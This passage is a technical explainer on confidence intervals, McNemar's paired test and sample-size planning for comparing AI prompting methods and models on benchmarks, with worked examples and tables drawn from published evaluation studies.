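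Arawjo used a different design in his September 2026 simulations. He fixed 12 true accuracies between 2% and 98% and drew 2,000 samples for each combination of accuracy and sample size. He also drew random subsets from real benchmark results, treating the score on the full set as the true accuracy. The real data included six models on nine benchmarks and a separate collection of 15 other models, each paired with one benchmark.

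Arawjo included the bootstrap, which many researchers use because it needs no formula. A program draws n items from the sample with replacement, calculates the score, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals.

| Items | Wilson, simulated | Wald, simulated | Bootstrap, simulated | Wilson, real data | Wald, real data | Bootstrap, real data |
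|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 95.6% | 69.1% | 69.4% | 96.1% | 84.9% | 85.5% |
| 30 | 95.9% | 80.3% | 79.7% | 95.6% | 90.7% | 90.9% |
| 50 | 95.2% | 87.5% | 87.8% | 95.8% | 92.9% | 93.6% |
| 80 | 96.0% | 90.1% | 90.4% | 96.1% | 94.0% | 94.9% |
| 100 | 94.6% | 91.3% | 91.4% | 96.2% | 94.9% | 95.3% |

The bootstrap does no better than the Wald interval because it has the same weakness. If all 15 answers in a sample are right, every resample also scores 100%, and the interval has zero width. A model with a true accuracy of 98% gets all 15 right 74% of the time.

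Coverage is better on the real data, probably because 7 of the 12 simulated accuracies are at most 10% or at least 90%, while fewer real scores are so extreme. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. For single accuracy scores, his real data clearly support this at 15 or 30 items, but at 80 or 100 items the bootstrap reached about 95% coverage. At those larger sizes, the main reasons to use the Wilson interval are that it takes no extra work and also works for extreme scores.

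His results also test the Bayesian interval in a setting where its prior doesn't guarantee the outcome. Its average coverage on the simulated data was 94.9%, but in the worst combination of accuracy and sample size it fell to 81.0%, compared with 90.8% for the Wilson interval. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong items, while Bowyer and colleagues recommend either interval.

### Guaranteed or average coverage

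The Clopper–Pearson interval is the only one of the four whose coverage never falls below 95%, whatever the true accuracy. Its coverage is usually above 95%, however, so it is wider than it needs to be. Statisticians have argued for decades about whether the guarantee justifies the extra width.

Brown and colleagues call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and reject it for practical use unless someone insists on its coverage guarantee. For a nominal level of 95%, Agresti and Coull found that its coverage, averaged over all true accuracies, was 98.0% with 15 items and still 96.5% with 100, while the Wilson interval had 95.3% and 95.1%. With 50 items, the Wilson interval's coverage was between 93% and 97% for 94% of all possible accuracies, compared with 62% for the Clopper–Pearson interval.

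They also argue that most people take "95% confidence" as a statement about typical performance. Someone who computes intervals for many models and benchmarks over the years wants about 95% of those intervals to be right, and a method with average coverage near 95% provides that.

Defenders of the guarantee reply that adequate average coverage isn't enough, because each configuration has one true accuracy and the evaluator doesn't know whether coverage is too low at that value. Casella, in a comment published with Brown and colleagues' article, wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Corcoran and Mehta, in another comment, objected to treating coverage above and below the stated level as equally bad.

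Agresti and Coull found that with 100 items, the Wilson interval's coverage drops to 83.8% at true accuracies of about 0.2% and 99.8%. This happens because the interval for 1 right answer in 100 starts at 0.18% (see the table of extreme results). If the true accuracy is just below that, the interval misses it whenever there is at least one right answer, which happens about 16% of the time. Larger samples move the dips in coverage closer to 0 and 100% but don't make them shallower. The dips are very narrow, though, and with 100 items coverage falls below 90% for only 0.2% of all possible accuracies.

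Near 100% accuracy, the intervals that miss the true value at this dip also err on the side of caution. If a model with a true error rate below 0.18% happens to make one error in the sample, the interval overstates its error rate. When errors are rare, the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson methods give nearly the same upper limit on the error rate. With 0, 1 or 2 errors in 100 items, the limits are 3.7%, 5.4% and 7.0% for Wilson and 3.6%, 5.4% and 7.0% for Clopper–Pearson.

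The guarantee also makes the intervals only modestly wider. Arawjo's Clopper–Pearson intervals were on average 10% wider than the Wilson intervals on simulated data and 11% wider on real data. He also scored each interval by its width plus, if it missed the true value, 40 times the distance of the miss. Clopper–Pearson scored only 2% to 3% worse, because it missed rarely enough to offset most of the extra width. For method B, using Clopper–Pearson adds about half a point to each side of the interval. Matching the Wilson interval's width would take about 11 more items, or about $5 at the earlier price of 43.84 cents per long answer.

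Some of the arguments for guaranteed coverage support intervals other than Clopper–Pearson. Corcoran and Mehta tested two less conservative methods whose coverage also never falls below 95%. With 25 items, these intervals were at most 2.5 points wider in total than the Jeffreys interval, and in places they were narrower than the Wilson interval. Corcoran and Mehta consider both methods uniformly better than Clopper–Pearson, and Brown and colleagues agree that better exact methods exist. However, the two methods need special programs, whereas SciPy, a widely used Python library, offers both Clopper–Pearson and Wilson. Clopper–Pearson remains common in practice. Thulin notes in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) that exact intervals are abundant in applied work despite criticism from methodologists.

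The Wilson interval is the better default for prompting-method scores. A paper that compares several methods on several tasks reports dozens of scores, so its readers rely on average coverage, and the accuracies at which the Wilson interval has poor coverage seldom occur. Clopper–Pearson makes sense when an evaluator has promised at least 95% coverage, for example in a contract, and can't rule out any accuracy in advance. Either choice is defensible if the evaluator makes it before seeing the results and reports it.

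### How wide the interval is at common sample sizes

Readers also need to know what an error bar represents. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo complains that AI companies often draw bars that extend one standard error to each side of a score, sometimes without labeling them. Such a bar contains the true score only about 68% of the time. For method B, it would run from 65.4% to 74.6%, about half the width of a 95% interval.

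The final table gives half the width of the 95% Wilson interval, in percentage points. The Clopper–Pearson half-width is larger by about a point at 50 items, half a point at 100 and less than 0.1 points at 1,000. Both intervals are symmetric around the score only when it is 50%. For 90 right answers out of 100, the Wilson interval is 82.6% to 94.5%, which extends 7.4 points below the score and 4.5 points above it.

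| Items | Score of 50% | Score of 70% | Score of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.4 | 12.3 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 9.6 | 8.8 | 6.0 |
| 200 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| 400 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 1.9 |

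## How should two methods be compared on the same items?

The 95% Wilson intervals for method A (68.9% to 85.0%) and method B (60.4% to 78.1%) overlap, so a reader who compares error bars by eye would conclude that the 8-point gap is not significant. Checking for overlap can miss significant differences between separate samples. When both methods have answered the same 100 items, it also leaves out the most useful evidence, which is how often one method got an item right that the other got wrong.

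### Overlapping error bars

Schenker and Gentleman (2001), in *On judging the significance of differences*, described the overlap check as common among data analysts. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for authors and reviewers, still warns against it, and Arawjo describes it as common in AI evaluation.

Some algebra shows how strict the check is. Suppose the two methods answered separate samples and each score has a standard error of s. The textbook intervals separate only when the scores differ by more than

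1.96s + 1.96s = 3.92s

The standard error of the difference is √(s² + s²), or 1.41s. A test at the 5% level therefore calls the difference significant when it exceeds

1.96 · √2 · s = 2.77s

For the bars not to overlap, the difference must therefore be √2 (about 1.41) times as large as the test requires. With the standard errors of A and B (4.1 and 4.6 points), the difference becomes significant at 12.1 points, but the bars overlap until it reaches 17.1. The difference is significant if 95% intervals from separate samples don't overlap, but it may also be significant when they do.

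Calling two methods different only when their 95% intervals don't overlap amounts to testing at a level of about 0.6% instead of 5%. The simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values* are consistent with this. In one set of 10,000 comparisons between samples from populations with the same mean, the 95% intervals overlapped 99.5% of the time. The 84% intervals overlapped 95.4% of the time, which is close to a 5% test. An evaluator who expects readers to compare bars by eye could draw 84% intervals and label them, provided the samples are separate.

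Bars of one standard error, which some AI companies use, cause the opposite mistake. They stop overlapping when the difference exceeds 2s, which is well below the threshold for significance, and two equally accurate methods would show separate bars about 16% of the time.

### The test for separate samples

The p-value of about 0.20 given earlier for separate samples comes from the two-proportion test. The evaluator estimates one shared accuracy, p̄, from all the answers together, as the null hypothesis assumes, and divides the observed difference by the standard error that p̄ implies:

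z = (p̂_A − p̂_B) / √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n)

For 78 and 70 right answers out of 100, p̄ is 74% and z is 0.08/0.062 = 1.29.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian interval for small independent samples. With uniform priors, the posteriors for A and B are Beta(79, 23) and Beta(71, 31). A program draws a few thousand pairs of accuracies from them, subtracts B's accuracy from A's in each pair, and takes the middle 95% of the differences. This gives about −4 to 20 points, the same as the textbook interval. Given those priors, there is also about a 90% chance that A is the more accurate method, a probability that many readers want and a p-value doesn't provide.

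Both calculations suit methods run on different items. They are also the fallback for a reader who has only two published accuracies, but an evaluator who ran both methods on the same items can make a better comparison.

### Why only the disagreements count

When both methods answer the same n items, each item has one of four outcomes.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | both right | b items |
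| **A wrong** | c items | both wrong |

The b + c items that exactly one method gets right are called discordant, and their share of the sample is the disagreement rate. For each item, let D be A's result minus B's, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. D is +1 for the b items that only A gets right, −1 for the c items that only B gets right, and 0 for the rest. The average of D over the sample is (b − c)/n, which is A's score minus B's.

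Let P_b and P_c be the probabilities of the two kinds of discordant item. The mean of D is P_b − P_c. Since D² equals 1 for every discordant item and 0 for every other item, the mean of D² is P_b + P_c. The variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean:

Var(D) = P_b + P_c − (P_b − P_c)²

Dividing by n, taking the square root and putting in the observed shares gives the standard error of the paired difference:

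SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The remaining items enter this formula only through n, so it doesn't matter whether they were easy for both methods or hard for both. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) shows that deleting all the items on which two models agree leaves the ratio of the difference to its standard error under the null hypothesis unchanged. The deleted items affect only the size of the difference. A split of 9 to 1 among the discordant items is an 8-point gap in a sample of 100 and a 0.8-point gap in a sample of 1,000, but the evidence that one method is better is equally strong in both.

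Miller writes the same standard error in terms of the correlation between the two methods' results:

SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · SE_A · SE_B · correlation)

The correlation is usually positive, because items that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. If both scores have the same standard error, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance of the difference, so the paired design is as precise as two separate samples of twice the size. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but his formula gives a half.) Miller calls this reduction in variance "free", and it requires only that both methods be given the same items.

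By this formula, the standard error of the difference is largest, at SE_A + SE_B, when the correlation is −1. A reader who concludes that two methods differ only when their error bars don't overlap is in effect assuming this correlation, which means that one method succeeds exactly where the other fails.

### McNemar's test

Quinn McNemar published a significance test for paired results in 1947. If two methods have the same true accuracy, P_b = P_c, and each discordant item is equally likely to favour either method. The number of discordant items that favour A then has the same distribution as the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin.

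The exact version of the test uses the binomial probabilities for those tosses. With K as the number of heads,

exact p = 2 · P(K ≥ the larger of b and c)

The factor of 2 makes the test two-sided, which is appropriate when either method could turn out better. Suppose 9 discordant items favour A and 1 favours B. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of 10 tosses, 10 have exactly 9 heads and 1 has 10 heads, so p = 2 × 11/1,024 = 0.021.

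The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split in each tail:

mid-p = exact p − P(K = b)

For a split of 9 against 1, the mid-p value is 0.021 − 10/1,024 = 0.012. If b and c are equal, the mid-p value is 1 minus half the probability of that split. In a spreadsheet, `2*BINOM.DIST(1, 10, 0.5, TRUE)` returns the exact p-value for 9 against 1, and subtracting `BINOM.DIST(1, 10, 0.5, FALSE)` gives the mid-p value.

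A large-sample version of the test divides b − c by √(b + c) and compares the result with a normal distribution. The p-value here is 0.011.

### One gap, three verdicts

Methods A and B scored 78 and 70 on the same 100 items. Many different sets of item-level results could produce those totals, and the table shows three.

| Only A right | Only B right | Both right | Both wrong | SE of the difference | Exact p | Mid-p |
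|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 69 | 21 | 3.1 points | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 14 | 6 | 64 | 16 | 4.4 points | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 24 | 16 | 54 | 6 | 6.3 points | 0.27 | 0.21 |

In the first case, B solves almost no items that A misses, and the evidence for A is fairly strong. In the last case, the two methods fail on largely different items, and the 8-point gap could easily be due to chance. The correlations between the methods' results are 0.76, 0.50 and −0.03 in the three cases. Because the last correlation is near zero, pairing leaves the standard error about the same as for separate samples (6.2 points).

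Two accuracies and a sample size are not generally enough to tell whether one method beat the other, but they do limit the possible number of discordant items. That number is at least the gap in correct answers, which is 8 here, and at most the total number of wrong answers, 22 + 30 = 52 (or the total number of right answers, if that is smaller). The exact p-value could therefore be anywhere from 0.008, for a split of 8 to 0, to 0.33, for a split of 30 to 22.

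The limits are narrower when both methods score very high. With scores of 98 and 90, the methods give only 12 wrong answers in all, so the weakest possible split is 10 to 2. That split has an exact p-value of 0.04, so the difference is significant whichever items the methods failed.

In most other cases readers need the item-level results, and researchers should publish them. A file with one row per item and a column of zeros and ones for each method is enough. The counts b and c would be enough for a single pair of methods, but a study of a dozen configurations has 66 pairs, and readers may care about one that the researchers didn't report. Miller asks only for the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation for each comparison, which also allow a reader to recover b and c. Researchers already have the item-level results when they compute an accuracy, and the LM Evaluation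 Harness, a widely used evaluation program, provides a score for every item.

### Exact or mid-p?

The two versions of the test give different results most often in borderline cases. With an 8-point gap on 100 items, the exact test gives a significant result with up to 12 discordant items, and the mid-p test with up to 16. If the discordant items split 11 to 3, for example, the exact p-value is 0.057 and the mid-p value is 0.035.

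If two methods are equally accurate, the exact test gives a significant result at most 5% of the time. In practice the rate is much lower when there are few discordant items, because only a few splits are possible and the significant ones have a combined probability well below 5%. With 5 discordant items, even a 5–0 split gives p = 0.0625, so no result can be significant.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often each version of the test gives a false positive in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. They added up the probabilities of all possible outcomes, so their figures contain no simulation noise.

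| Version | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate | Scenarios above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.0% | 3.7% | none |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% | none |
| Large-sample | 4.3% | 5.4% | 29% |

The mid-p test isn't guaranteed in theory to keep the false-positive rate below 5%, but it did so in every scenario. The exact test is more cautious and so misses more real differences. To detect a 25-point difference 80% of the time, it needed 49 pairs on average, compared with 43 for the mid-p test. Fagerland and colleagues advise against using the exact test in any situation. One of their examples is a study of 161 cancer patients, of whom 16 had a complete response only after a further round of treatment and 6 only before it. The exact p-value is 0.053 and the mid-p value is 0.035, so the difference is significant at the 5% level only under the mid-p test.

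Arawjo also recommends the mid-p test, based on simulations of AI evaluations. On real benchmark results, it gave false positives 3.2% of the time and the exact test 1.7%, and it detected 33.5% of the real differences compared with 29.0%. In its worst setting the mid-p test reached 8.7%. That figure looks alarming, but Arawjo ran only 300 repetitions per setting, and the exact test, which cannot truly exceed 5%, reached 6.3%. At least part of the excess is noise. (His tables also include a sign test and a permutation test, whose figures match those of the exact test because all three are the same test when items are marked right or wrong.)

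The mid-p test is the better default for a comparison on 100 or 200 items. An evaluator should choose it before seeing the results, since anyone who can choose between p-values of 0.057 and 0.035 afterwards will be tempted to report the smaller one.

### An interval for the paired difference

A p-value doesn't show how large the advantage might be. The textbook interval for a paired difference is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 times the paired standard error derived above. It has the same weakness as the Wald interval for a single score, since it shrinks to a point if the two methods agree on every item in the sample, because b and c are then both zero.

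Bonett and Price (2012), in *Adjusted Wald Confidence Interval for a Difference of Binomial Proportions*, proposed a remedy much like Agresti and Coull's shortcut for single scores. The evaluator adds two imaginary items to the sample, one that only A gets right and one that only B gets right:

p̃_b = (b + 1)/(n + 2)

p̃_c = (c + 1)/(n + 2)

The interval is then

(p̃_b − p̃_c) ± z · √((p̃_b + p̃_c − (p̃_b − p̃_c)²)/(n + 2))

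For the split of 9 to 1, p̃_b is 10/102 and p̃_c is 2/102. Their difference is 7.8 points, with a standard error of 3.3 points and an interval from 1.4 to 14.3 points. The next table gives results for all three cases.

| Only A right | Only B right | Textbook paired interval | Bonett–Price interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 2.0 to 14.0 points | 1.4 to 14.3 points |
| 14 | 6 | −0.6 to 16.6 points | −1.0 to 16.7 points |
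| 24 | 16 | −4.3 to 20.3 points | −4.5 to 20.2 points |

Even in the first case, where the difference is clearly significant, A's advantage could be anything from trivial to 14 points. In the second case, the interval includes zero but most of it favors A, so "no significant difference" would be a poor summary. If two methods agree on all 100 items, the Bonett–Price interval is −2.7 to 2.7 points.

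The formula is simple enough to use in a spreadsheet. *The Wald confidence interval for the difference between paired probabilities* (2024) documents an R function that applies it and limits the interval to between −100 and 100 percentage points.

Romano, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *Interval Estimation for the Difference between Correlated Proportions*, tested the Bonett–Price interval on 405 combinations of sample size, correlation and true difference, with 100,000 simulated samples for each. With 10 pairs, the textbook interval contained the true difference 89% of the time on average and the Bonett–Price interval 97%. With 50 pairs the figures were 94% and 95%, and with 100 pairs both were 95%. A third method, which needs an iterative calculation, tended to give intervals that were too wide. In these simulations, the adjustment made little difference at the sample sizes most prompting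 studies use. It matters when discordant items are rare, as when two methods behave almost identically or both score near 100%.

### Bayesian intervals and the bootstrap

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a different interval for paired results. They assume that each method has its own accuracy, with a uniform prior, and that the two methods' results on the same item are correlated, with a prior that favours positive correlations. They draw 10,000 combinations of two accuracies and a correlation from these priors, weight each combination by the probability it gives to the observed results, and resample the combinations according to those weights. The interval is the middle 95% of the resampled differences in accuracy.

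In their simulations, the textbook paired interval and the bootstrap fell far short of the stated coverage in small samples, while the Bayesian interval came close to it. They didn't test the Bonett–Price interval. Arawjo tested both and prefers Bonett–Price. The table shows how often the nominal 95% intervals in his study contained the true difference. The bootstrap here resamples whole items, so it keeps each item's two results together.

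| Items | Bonett–Price, simulated | Bayesian, simulated | Bootstrap, simulated | Bonett–Price, real data | Bayesian, real data | Bootstrap, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 99.2% | 98.6% | 62.9% | 98.2% | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| 50 | 97.5% | 97.3% | 82.8% | 96.9% | 96.1% | 93.5% |
| 100 | 96.7% | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.8% | 96.2% | 95.5% |

Arawjo prefers the Bonett–Price interval mainly because of the worst case. In its least favourable setting, the Bonett–Price interval had 91.7% coverage and the Bayesian interval 89.0%. With 300 repetitions per setting, each percentage has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so the gap is weak evidence. On average, the Bayesian interval was closer to 95%. It also excluded zero more often when a difference existed (24% versus 20%), but did so slightly more often when none existed, too. On the real data, the two methods had almost identical values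 of Arawjo's combined score for width and misses (0.351 and 0.352).

The disagreement is therefore small for samples of up to 100 items, and either interval is defensible. For larger samples there is more reason to choose Bonett–Price, because Arawjo reports that the Bayesian interval deteriorates beyond about 125 items. The sampling method is a likely cause, since fewer of the 10,000 random combinations fit the data as the sample grows, and the interval then depends on a handful of draws. More draws should help, but the Bonett–Price formula avoids the problem. The Bonett–Price interval also agrees well with the mid-p test, though the two can conflict at the margin. For a split of 12 to 4 on 100 items, the mid-p value is 0.049 but the interval just includes zero.

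Arawjo's warning against using the bootstrap below 100 items has more support for paired comparisons than for single scores. In the simulations, the bootstrap's coverage was still below 89% at 100 items. But the simulations deliberately include cases where nearly all the discordant items favour one method, and on real results coverage reached 95.5% at 100 items. A researcher who has already published a bootstrap interval for 100 ordinary items probably doesn't need to redo it, but an interval for 15 or 30 items is likely to be too narrow.

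### Detecting damage to a model

In a paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, Kübler and colleagues at Amazon used McNemar's test to check whether quantization makes a model less accurate. Quantization makes a model cheaper to run by storing or processing its numbers with fewer bits. The comparison is paired, like that between A and B, with the original and quantized models in place of the two prompting methods. The researchers used a one-sided exact test because they only wanted to know whether the model got worse. When accuracy has dropped, this test gives half the p-value of a two-sided test.

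In a test of several models on six benchmarks with 25,282 items in total, repeating the same command on a model with 8 billion parameters changed the result for 1.3% of the items, because tiny rounding errors can add up and alter an answer. Moving the model to different hardware changed the result for 2.7%. Neither change produced a significant drop in accuracy.

Two quantized versions of that model show why the direction of the disagreements matters. Both disagreed with the original on about 9% of the items. In one version, the changes went about equally in both directions, and accuracy rose by 0.04 points (p = 0.60). In the other, roughly 1,240 items went from right to wrong and 1,040 from wrong to right, and accuracy fell by 0.79 points, from about 42.4% to 41.7% (p = 0.00002). The paired standard error of this drop was 0.19 points. Treating the two scores as independent would have given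 a standard error of 0.44 points and left the result in doubt.

The paper's headline claim is that the method can confidently detect a drop of only 0.3 points, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the 0.79-point drop. It comes from a larger model tested on 20,282 items, where the three ways of combining the benchmarks gave p-values of 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. Kübler and colleagues count a drop as significant if any of the three is below 0.05, which could produce false alarms up to 15% of the time.

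They also suggest saving money by removing items whose results rarely change. They ran the original model ten times with some randomness on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and dropped the items that gave the same result every time. This cut the benchmark by almost half but kept 86% and 89% of the discordant items for two quantized versions. This is riskier when comparing prompting methods, because the filter would remove an item that the model always fails when it answers directly, even though step-by-step reasoning might solve it.

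Kübler and colleagues could detect such small drops because they had over 20,000 items and two nearly identical models. On 100 items, a disagreement rate of 9% would leave 9 discordant items. One method would have to do better on at least 8 of them for a significant result, a gap of at least 7 points.

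## How small a difference can a sample of a given size detect?

The 7-point minimum above applies to the observed gap. To plan a study, an evaluator needs the minimum detectable difference, which is the smallest true difference that the study would detect with a chosen probability, called its power. Most researchers choose 80% power, so the test will miss a true difference of that size one time in five.

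### The sample-size formula

Let δ be the true difference between two methods and SE the standard error of the observed difference. The test gives a significant result when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Over repeated samples, the observed difference approximately follows a normal distribution centred on δ. About 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. For 80% of samples to pass the threshold, δ must therefore be 0.84 standard errors above it:

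δ = (1.96 + 0.84) · SE = 2.80 · SE

When both methods answer the same N items, SE is √(Var(D)/N), where D is an item's result under A minus its result under B. Substituting this and solving for N gives

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² · Var(D)/δ²

The previous section showed that Var(D) is the disagreement rate, r, minus the squared difference. The number of items needed is then

N = 7.85 · (r − δ²)/δ²

and the minimum detectable difference for a given N is

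δ = 2.80 · √(r/(N + 7.85))

The two accuracies no longer appear in the formula, although they limit how high the disagreement rate can be. If the methods are tested on separate samples, p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) replaces Var(D), and N is the number of items for each method.

Suppose the running example's scores of 78% and 70% are the true accuracies and the methods disagree on 20% of items, as in the split of 14 to 6. The paired test then needs N = 7.85 × (0.20 − 0.0064)/0.0064, or about 240 items, while separate samples would need about 470 items for each method. With only 100 items, the paired test would detect the 8-point difference about 44% of the time, compared with the roughly 25% given earlier for separate samples.

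The number of paired items needed depends heavily on the disagreement rate. At a rate of 10%, as in the split of 9 to 1, about 115 would be enough. At 40%, as in the split of 24 to 16, the study would need about 480, slightly more than with separate samples.

### What common sample sizes can detect

The table gives minimum detectable differences in percentage points for 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level. The column for separate samples assumes the two accuracies average 70%.

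| Items per method | Separate samples | Paired, 40% disagreement | Paired, 20% disagreement | Paired, 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8 | 17.1 | 12.1 | 8.5 |
| 200 | 12.7 | 12.3 | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| 400 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 6.2 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 2.8 |

If two methods were each 70% accurate and their successes were independent, they would disagree on about 42% of items, so the columns for separate samples and 40% disagreement have similar values.

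Detecting a smaller difference requires many more items. At 20% disagreement, a study needs 621 items to detect a difference of 5 points, 1,737 for 3 points and 3,917 for 2 points. At the earlier price of 43.84 cents per long answer, running 3,917 items would cost about $1,700 for one method on one task.

For separate samples, the formula above can be checked against a published table. *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, from MRC CBU, a psychology research unit in Cambridge, lists 295 items per group for accuracies of 70% and 80%, and 358 for 60% and 70%. The formula gives 291 and 354 because it uses a slightly different approximation.

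### Too few discordant items

The formula relies on a normal approximation, which works well if the sample contains enough discordant items. With 100 items, 20% disagreement and a true difference of 12 points, the formula gives a power of 80%. Calculating the power from the probabilities of all possible outcomes gives 79% for the mid-p test and 74% for the exact test. An evaluator who plans to use the exact test therefore needs a larger sample than the formula gives.

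The approximation gets worse as the number of discordant items falls. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026, *Qistas*) report the exact test's power as a function of the number of discordant pairs. Their protocol checks, among other things, whether a model refuses requests about one Iraqi community more often than matching requests about another. The next table converts some of their figures to gaps on 100 items and compares them with the formula.

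| Discordant items out of 100 | Split needed for 80% power | Equivalent gap | Gap from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 96:4 | 5.5 points | 6.6 points |
| 9 | 91:9 | 7.4 points | 8.1 points |
| 15 | 84:16 | 10.2 points | 10.4 points |
| 25 | 77:23 | 13.5 points | 13.5 points |

The split is the true share of discordant items that favour each method. In the first row, the formula gives an impossible answer, since methods that disagree on 6% of items can't differ by 6.6 points. This happens whenever the expected number of discordant items is below about 8. (The exact figures treat the number of discordant items as known, whereas in a real study it varies from sample to sample.)

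The exact test also requires a minimum observed gap, because five discordant items are never enough for significance. Six that all favour one method give p = 2 × 0.5⁶ = 0.031, so the gap must be at least 6 points on 100 items, or 20 points on 30 items. The mid-p test needs only five that all favour one method, which lowers the minimum to 5 points on 100 items and about 17 on 30. Any discordant item that favours the other method raises the required gap.

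Suppose that methods A and B disagree on 20% of items and B never solves an item that A misses, so that A is truly 20 points better. A sample of 30 items would still reach the floor of six discordant items only 57% of the time. At that disagreement rate, the exact test can't reach 80% power on 30 items for any true difference. Alseelawi and Aljumaily met this problem while planning their refusal test and raised the number of pairs from 30 to 50, but they still describe the test as a detector of strong asymmetries.

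### Estimating the disagreement rate in advance

An evaluator has to guess the disagreement rate before the study, and can base the guess on the items set aside for tuning. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) compared the 144 models on the leaderboard of SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark. They found a correlation of 0.99 between two models' agreement rate on the validation items and their agreement rate on the test items.

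A small trial run gives a much rougher estimate of the disagreement rate than SQuAD's validation set, which has thousands of items. If two methods disagree on 10 of 50 trial items, the 95% Wilson interval for the disagreement rate is 11% to 33%. Detecting an 8-point difference could then take from 130 to 400 items. An evaluator for whom a mistake would be serious should plan with a rate near the upper end. Without any trial data, the column for separate samples is a cautious choice, because methods run on the same model seldom disagree more often than unrelated methods would.

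### Which leaderboard gaps are large enough?

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applied the formula to item-level results from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. The study compared five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks of reasoning, common sense and mathematics. Five models form 10 pairs, so the four benchmarks gave 40 comparisons. For each one, Kotawala calculated how many items a study would need to have 80% power to detect a difference as large as the one observed. Eleven of the 40 comparisons were "unresolved", meaning that the benchmark had fewer items than that.

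| Observed gap | Comparisons | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 point | 3 | 3 |
| 1 to 2 points | 4 | 4 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 |
| 5 to 15 points | 17 | 0 |
| Over 15 points | 6 | 0 |

The boundary therefore lies between 2 and 5 points for these benchmarks, which have between 1,172 and 10,042 items. It is considerably higher for smaller samples. On ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 science questions, gemma-7b and Llama-3-8B disagreed on 178 items, or 15%. At that rate, the minimum detectable difference is 10.5 points with a sample of 100 items and 7.6 points with 200.

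A difference can be significant and still count as "unresolved", because significance requires 1.96 standard errors and Kotawala's criterion requires 2.80. On HellaSwag, where models choose the most plausible continuation of a text, the same two models differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 items. The mid-p value was 0.049, but the formula required 20,255 items. Any result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 comes from a sample about half as large as the formula requires for the observed gap.

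Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair, this ratio of actual to required items contains the same information as the p-value. The ratio also depends on the observed gap, which may be far from the true one. Card and colleagues advise against calculating power from a study's own result for the same reasons. The formula is more useful before a study, with the evaluator choosing the difference to detect.

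Kotawala tested the formula as a planning tool, with encouraging results. In simulations with 500 items and a predicted power of 80%, the mid-p test had a median power of 79% and the exact test 76%. Kotawala then took three pairs of real models with gaps of 6 to 10 points and drew 1,000 samples of the recommended size for each pair. The difference was significant in 80% to 83% of the samples. With samples a fifth smaller, this share fell to about 70%.

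Disagreement rates varied widely on a second leaderboard, MMLU-Pro. Kotawala compared each of the top ten models with the next on the benchmark's 12,032 items, and four of the nine comparisons were unresolved. The models in first and second place differed by 1.2 points and disagreed on 3% of items, so 1,697 items would have been enough to tell them apart. Those in fifth and sixth place differed by more, 1.9 points, but needed 5,787 items because they disagreed on 26%. Several of the top models have nearly identical names and are probably variants of one another, which would explain their low disagreement.

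### Paired formulas and a factor-of-two mistake

Across the 40 comparisons, pairing reduced the required number of items by a median factor of 2.15 (interquartile range 1.60 to 2.75). At 70% accuracy, a factor of 2.15 corresponds to a disagreement rate of about 20%, so the 20% column of the table is a reasonable starting point. However, the comparisons were between different models, and two prompting methods on one model may agree more or less often.

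Kotawala describes this as a saving over Miller's formula, which the paper calls unpaired. That description is wrong. Miller states that his sample-size formula assumes a paired analysis:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² · (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ²

The two z-values are 1.96 and 0.84 for the usual choices. Each item has an average score under each method over many hypothetical runs, and ω² is the variance across items of the difference between these averages. σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much an item's result varies from run to run, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers the evaluator collects per item. With one answer per item, the three terms add up to Var(D), and Miller's formula is the same as the one above. Kotawala's 2.15 is still a valid comparison of paired and separate samples.

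In Miller's main example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000. The example sets ω² to 1/9 because of the arithmetic slip noted in the previous section. His stated assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the requirement to 727 questions. In his example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points (12.9 to 6.8 with the corrected variance). If enough questions exist, spending the same money on 1,980 different ones would be better, as it would lower the minimum to about 4 points.

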